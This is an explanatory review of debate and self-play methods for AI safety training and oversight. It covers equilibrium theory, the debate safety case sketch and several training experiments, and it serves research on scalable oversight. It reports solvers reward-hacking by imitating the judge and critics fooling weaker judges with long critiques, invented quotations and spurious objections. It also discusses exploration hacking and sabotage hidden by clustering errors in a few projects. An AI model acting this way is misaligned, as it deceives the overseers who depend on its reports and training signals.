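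The two methods also differed in more than weight sharing. Self-RedTeam updated the whole model, while the alternative froze it and trained only adapters. Freezing the model may have preserved abilities that full training damaged, which would help the adapters most at small sizes. A cleaner experiment would compare two role-specific adapters with one shared adapter.

The Self-RedTeam baseline may also have been unusually weak. Liu and colleagues report that their training cut the 7B model's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 86.4% to 48.9%. In La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the rate fell only from 89.7% to 72.6%, while La Malfa and colleagues' own adapters had a rate of 75.6%. Differences in checkpoints or test settings could explain the gap between the two Self-RedTeam results, but the gap makes the ranking of the two methods less certain.

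Even if the gradients did not conflict, an attacker that shares weights with the defender could be weak because it has the same blind spots. KataGo's self-play probably missed the ring attack for the same reason. Separate adapters only partly address this, since both start from the same frozen model and may inherit its mistakes. Testing against attackers trained from other models would be more likely to find those mistakes.

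Results outside safety training are also mixed. *Tool-R0* found that sharing weights between roles hurt, while *ANCORA* found that it helped. Together, they don't support a general rule for or against giving opposed roles separate weights.

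## 2018 to 2026: debate training and the equilibrium it assumes

Debate also gives one model opposing roles, but its purpose is to get trustworthy answers to questions that people cannot check themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The roles differ only in who speaks first, so choosing the order by coin toss makes the game symmetric, and one network can play both sides.

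The central claim of "AI safety via debate" (2018) is that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie. Counting primes shows how this could work. One debater, the claimant, states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many are in each half of that range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The other debater, the challenger, picks a half to dispute, and the claimant splits that count again. After 30 rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

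A perfect challenger always exposes a false total. But if each split contains only one false count and the challenger picks the wrong half 1% of the time, it misses about 26% of false totals over 30 splits, because 0.99³⁰ is about 0.74. A challenger that picks at random almost never exposes one. So the verdict is reliable only if training has brought the challenger close to its best play.

Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find approximate Nash equilibria and that training would be stable near them. They also described how training could fail by cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors: agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an agent that happens to become dishonest. They were optimistic partly because self-play had succeeded in Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. Researchers had not yet trained adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs.

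Later theory reduced the computing power that an honest debater needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) treats each question as a separate zero-sum game. In its protocols, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that runs within a fixed time limit and beats any opponent. The paper presents this as a justification for training by self-play, but the proof shows only that a good strategy exists. The hardness theorem for symmetric games shows that an equilibrium can exist without being easy to find.

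### What the safety case sketch requires

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a model that does AI research inside the company that built it. It makes four claims:

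1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

At a global equilibrium, neither debater can raise its expected payoff by switching to any other policy. A first-order equilibrium is not enough because it rules out only improvements from small policy changes. The table shows how the sketch would support the first claim.

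| What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Efficient models that play an approximate equilibrium exist | A mathematical proof |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in realistic time | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out as a table |
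| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | None yet |
| Exploration hacking has not happened | Guarantees that nobody yet knows how to obtain |

Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues say they focus on this obstacle mostly on a hunch. They have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at a local optimum, and they do not think the argument as a whole is strong with current techniques.

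Diminishing returns are weak evidence even for a local equilibrium, since a softmax policy that almost always plays rock also receives tiny updates.

The most direct test in the sketch is to freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward drops sharply, it was far from equilibrium. Researchers tested KataGo in the same way. A failed attack would prove little, particularly if the attacker started from the frozen model's own weights and shared its weaknesses. To check for a Nash equilibrium, the developer would have to repeat the test with the roles swapped. The average of the two attackers' gains in reward is a lower bound on exploitability in the game where a coin toss assigns the roles.

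### A game in which one side commits first

The sketch uses prover-estimator debate, a protocol that addresses a weakness of earlier designs, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. Even if both debaters know there is a flaw, neither can find it, so the honest debater cannot point it out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes who has to find the flaw. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If nobody can locate the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities to the subclaims. The prover cannot show that any one probability is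 unreasonable, so its argument fails.

This rule also defeats some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true. Lowering the probability of each from 1 to 0.99 lowers the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.37. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities barely change the conclusion's probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can beat any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average with comparable computing effort, even when the argument is unstable. The 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint by using a new definition of stability.

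The analysis uses a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. At equilibrium, the follower has a best response to every strategy the leader could have chosen, and the leader chooses the best strategy given those responses. The prover has to lead because the proof builds an honest estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the prover is fixed.

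In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, by contrast, neither player sees the other's strategy in advance, and both can use the same one. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who commits to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) breaks even against every strategy, so "always rock" is a best response for the follower. These two strategies can form a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could gain by switching to paper if the follower kept playing rock.

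The gap widens when each player must use a single set of weights. In the game f(x,y) = sin(x − y), no pair of weights is a Nash equilibrium, but every x is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium. Whatever x the leader chooses, a follower who sees it can win by 1 by choosing y = x + π/2, so every x is equally good for the leader.

In a zero-sum debate, a Stackelberg equilibrium is in principle never harder to reach than a Nash equilibrium, because any Nash equilibrium becomes a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower also has best responses to the strategies the leader does not use. But ordinary self-play is poorly suited to finding other Stackelberg equilibria. A natural method would train the estimator almost to convergence after each small change to the prover. If both roles share weights, every update to the estimator also changes the prover, so the prover never stays committed to a strategy.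 Separate networks or adapters avoid this problem.

### Regret minimization with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies

Elad Hazan and colleagues instead approached debate through regret minimization. In his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that debate has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strategies, perhaps more. Multiplicative weights is impractical at this size because it has to store a probability for every strategy.

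*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of strategies with an oracle, a procedure that returns the best argument against the opponent's past play. A capable language model would serve as the oracle. An exact oracle isn't enough by itself, because an efficient algorithm that relies on one can have regret of about √N with N strategies, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰.

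Adding randomness removes this barrier. The algorithm adds up what each argument would have earned against all past play, adds a random bonus to each total, and plays the argument with the highest result. The oracle finds that argument without listing the others. Expected regret after T rounds is then proportional to

√(T ln N)

For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is 693. Ignoring constant factors, regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

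As with other low-regret methods, the guarantee covers each player's average play, not the latest policy. It also counts each call to the oracle as one step. For a language model, finding the best argument is most of the difficulty, so the theorem assumes that much of the training problem is already solved.

*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) extended the approach to swap regret. This matters for self-play because, in almost every symmetric zero-sum game, two identical learners with low swap regret are close to equilibrium in most rounds. The paper assumes that an unknown set of r good arguments always earns more than all the others, as grammatical and relevant arguments might.

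Their basic algorithm starts with one arbitrary argument. For each argument in its current set, it adds the best replacement in hindsight. Because good arguments always earn more, every argument it adds is good, so it adds at most r. Swap regret is then at most proportional to √(T r³ ln r), however many bad arguments exist. Ignoring constants again, this bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 230,000 rounds for ten good arguments and 460 million for a hundred. To use the self-play result, a developer would also have to give both copies the same random numbers, or their strategies would diverge.

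Neither paper trained a language model with these algorithms, and Hazan called the 2023 version "not yet practical". Chen and colleagues tested the value of randomness on 100 reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Adding noise to the scores the debaters saw and to their choice of words increased the share of correct verdicts (one-tailed p = 0.045). This variant was the best of three, and the debaters did not learn between debates, so the result is weak evidence for the theory.

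### The first training experiments

Few researchers have used debate as a training signal. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an early gain. Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate on small models in *When Debate Fails* (2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a much more capable model to solve and criticize mathematics problems. None of these researchers measured how far their models were from equilibrium.

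| Experiment | Weights | Symmetric game? | Evidence about convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Shared | Yes, if chance assigns the sides | Win rates between checkpoints |
| Guan and Hou | Separate | No | Rewards, calibration and change from the starting model |
| Kenton and colleagues | Shared | No | Win rates between nearby checkpoints |

Arnesen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time and then replied to each other.

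Arnesen and colleagues trained a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play both sides. For each position, the model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and the researchers played the debate out from each speech to estimate the judge's final confidence in that side. They then used a modified form of direct preference optimization to make the better speech more likely, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

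Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over training, but showed no such rise when a model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent. Competition therefore seems to have made the arguments more informative, at least when debaters know something the judge does not.

The experiment provides less evidence about convergence. Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament between checkpoints and calculated Elo ratings from the results. As with KataGo, a checkpoint with a high rating could still lose heavily to an opponent outside the tournament.

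Guan and Hou came closer to the leader-follower order that the theory requires by updating the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover only after every fifth. They used Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same kind of reading questions. Stronger language models judged which subclaims were true, and the estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). This objective rewarded accuracy and was not the opposite of the prover's reward, so the game as trained was not zero-sum.

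Training had very little effect. With the 1B model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat. The larger models did no better. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations, and its estimator still fluctuated without steady improvement.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and gradient-based training. They also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts as likely contributors. These fit the evidence better, because the prover barely changed and so neither cycled nor converged to a bad equilibrium. In their sample transcript, subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so the prover may have lacked the basic skill the game requires. This setup did not learn, so the experiment does not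 show where training would lead with a stronger prover and estimator.

### A critic that needed a word limit

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both roles, and a prompt specifies which one. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver earns r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns 1 − r. Before penalties, the payoffs always sum to 1, so the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game.

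In the main experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They compared debate with training on the judge's votes alone and with training on the correct answers, which served as an approximate upper limit.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

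Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the other two methods, or 45% of the gap. More importantly, without a critic, the solver learned later in training to hack the reward, for example by inserting text that imitated the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable on tasks without known answers, where a developer could not pick out the best checkpoint.

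But these results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

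The critic's dominance may have been the game's equilibrium rather than a failure to converge. If a long critique beats every solution, right or wrong, the critic writes one at equilibrium. The solver's reward is then close to zero whatever it does, so it has no incentive to solve the problem. A better optimizer would reach this outcome faster. The word limit helped because it changed the rules of the game.

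Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them, often by picking at ambiguities in the problem's wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique then kept both the judge and the solver more accurate. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth at equilibrium, but a critic that earns reward only when the judge rejects a solution has no incentive to tell the truth when the solution is right.

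Kenton and colleagues looked for cycling by pairing solvers and critics from checkpoints up to 5% of training apart. Early in training, newer solvers did better against the same critic, and newer critics did better against the same solver. These trends faded after about 40% of training for the solver and 25% for the critic, and no clear cycle appeared. In a steady cycle like the one in sin(x − y), each version would keep beating slightly older ones, so the fading trends are some evidence against such a cycle. They do not rule out a strong attack that neither the solver nor the critic has learned.

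Each batch trained both roles, and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They note that the roles may interfere with each other, but they did not compare shared weights with separate ones. Other researchers have made that comparison for attackers and defenders in safety training. In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, which suggests that the two roles need to learn together.

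Related experiments had less encouraging results for the critic. Kenton and colleagues report that in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, replaced training with optimizing arguments when the model is used, which takes less compute. According to Kenton and colleagues, critiques improved accuracy in those tests, but optimizing the critic through self-play added little. Gould and colleagues worry that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate.

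### Learning from a judge that makes mistakes

Most theory of debate assumes that the players already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this. In each round, a proposer answers a new yes-or-no question and argues for that answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer. The paper counts how often the proposer is wrong.

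With a reliable judge, regret limits the number of mistakes. Call a round irrefutable if the proposer gives the correct answer and supports it with arguments that no reply can overturn. Suppose U of the T rounds are irrefutable. The responder had no way to win those, so its regret is its number of losses minus U. The proposer could have won every round, so its regret is simply its number of losses. Exactly one player loses each round, so the two regrets add up to T − U. Since the proposer is never wrong in an irrefutable round,

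mistakes ≤ T − U = proposer's regret + responder's regret

If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the error rate falls to zero, even if the debaters' strategies never settle down.

The bound depends on the responder exploiting its chances to win. In one example, the same question comes up every round and the proposer has two arguments. The first settles the question correctly, and the second makes the judge adopt whatever answer the responder supports. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins. With probability ¼, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder then supports the same wrong answer, the proposer wins every round and never corrects itself, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4. Against a responder that always disagrees, that number is at most 1.5. A shared network could get stuck in the same way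 if it had the same blind spot in both roles.

Lechner and colleagues also compared opponents with debaters that cooperate to learn the truth. They constructed a case in which opponents with the lowest possible worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperators are wrong at most once. This gap comes more from the objective of minimizing worst-case regret than from opposition. The case includes hard questions on which the proposer cannot avoid losing half the time, so it can lose just as many rounds on an easy question without increasing its worst-case regret. A proposer that remembered the judge's last verdict on the easy question would make at most one mistake there and have the same worst-case regret.

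An unreliable judge can cause debaters to make many more mistakes than it makes itself. Let d be the greatest number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperative debaters can be forced to make with a perfect judge, and suppose the judge gives k wrong verdicts. For every d, Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem in which any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to dk. With d = 20 and a judge that is wrong in 1% of rounds, the debaters' error rate could therefore be 20 times the judge's, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less over time. Lechner and colleagues also found a randomized method for cooperative debaters that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

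These are worst cases, and results may be better on real tasks. The judge used by Kenton and colleagues could solve only about two thirds of the problems itself, yet the solver's accuracy rose well above that.

### Whether good average behaviour is enough

A developer might reply that oversight doesn't require an equilibrium, only answers that are right most of the time. The safety case sketch is already partly consistent with this view, since it requires only an approximate equilibrium and allows a small error rate.

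A short calculation shows how approximate the equilibrium can be. Suppose that, in the symmetric game, some honest strategy at least breaks even against every opponent and beats any dishonest answer by an average of m. If a model is dishonest on a fraction q of questions, that strategy wins at least qm against it. Therefore

q ≤ exploitability/m

With an exploitability of 0.02 and m = 0.4, the model is dishonest on at most 5% of questions. The developer chooses the questions, so one dishonest answer hardly matters, unlike in safety training, where the attacker can send the same harmful request every time.

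The formula gives almost no assurance when a trick works on many questions. KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.473, and at that level the formula allows dishonesty on 95% of questions, even with the largest possible m of ½. However, high exploitability does not prove that a model's answers are bad, because a debater that loses to some bizarre critique may still answer most questions correctly.

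A low average error rate may not prevent sabotage if the errors are concentrated in a few projects. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a research project would take some minimum number of bad actions. Suppose that number is 50, and the model takes 1,000 actions per project with an error rate of 1%, or 10 mistakes per project on average. If the mistakes are independent, making 50 in one project is practically impossible. But the model could also average 10 by making 50 mistakes in every fifth project and none in the others. The sketch therefore relies on continued training and on resetting the model's computing environment between projects, which makes coordination harder. Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails where a few errors could cause great harm.

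The reply is strongest for tasks like mathematics, where developers can measure accuracy directly and need no equilibrium argument. But debate is most useful for tasks where they cannot measure accuracy. The equilibrium was supposed to replace measurement in those tasks, and without it developers have to assume that a model that behaves well on questions they can check will also behave well on questions they cannot.

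A developer could at least use tasks with known answers to test how risky that assumption is. They could freeze a trained solver, train a new critic against it with separate weights, and check whether the critic wins by exposing real errors or by fooling the judge. More debate training might fix real errors, but if the critic is fooling the judge, the developer needs a better judge or different rules.
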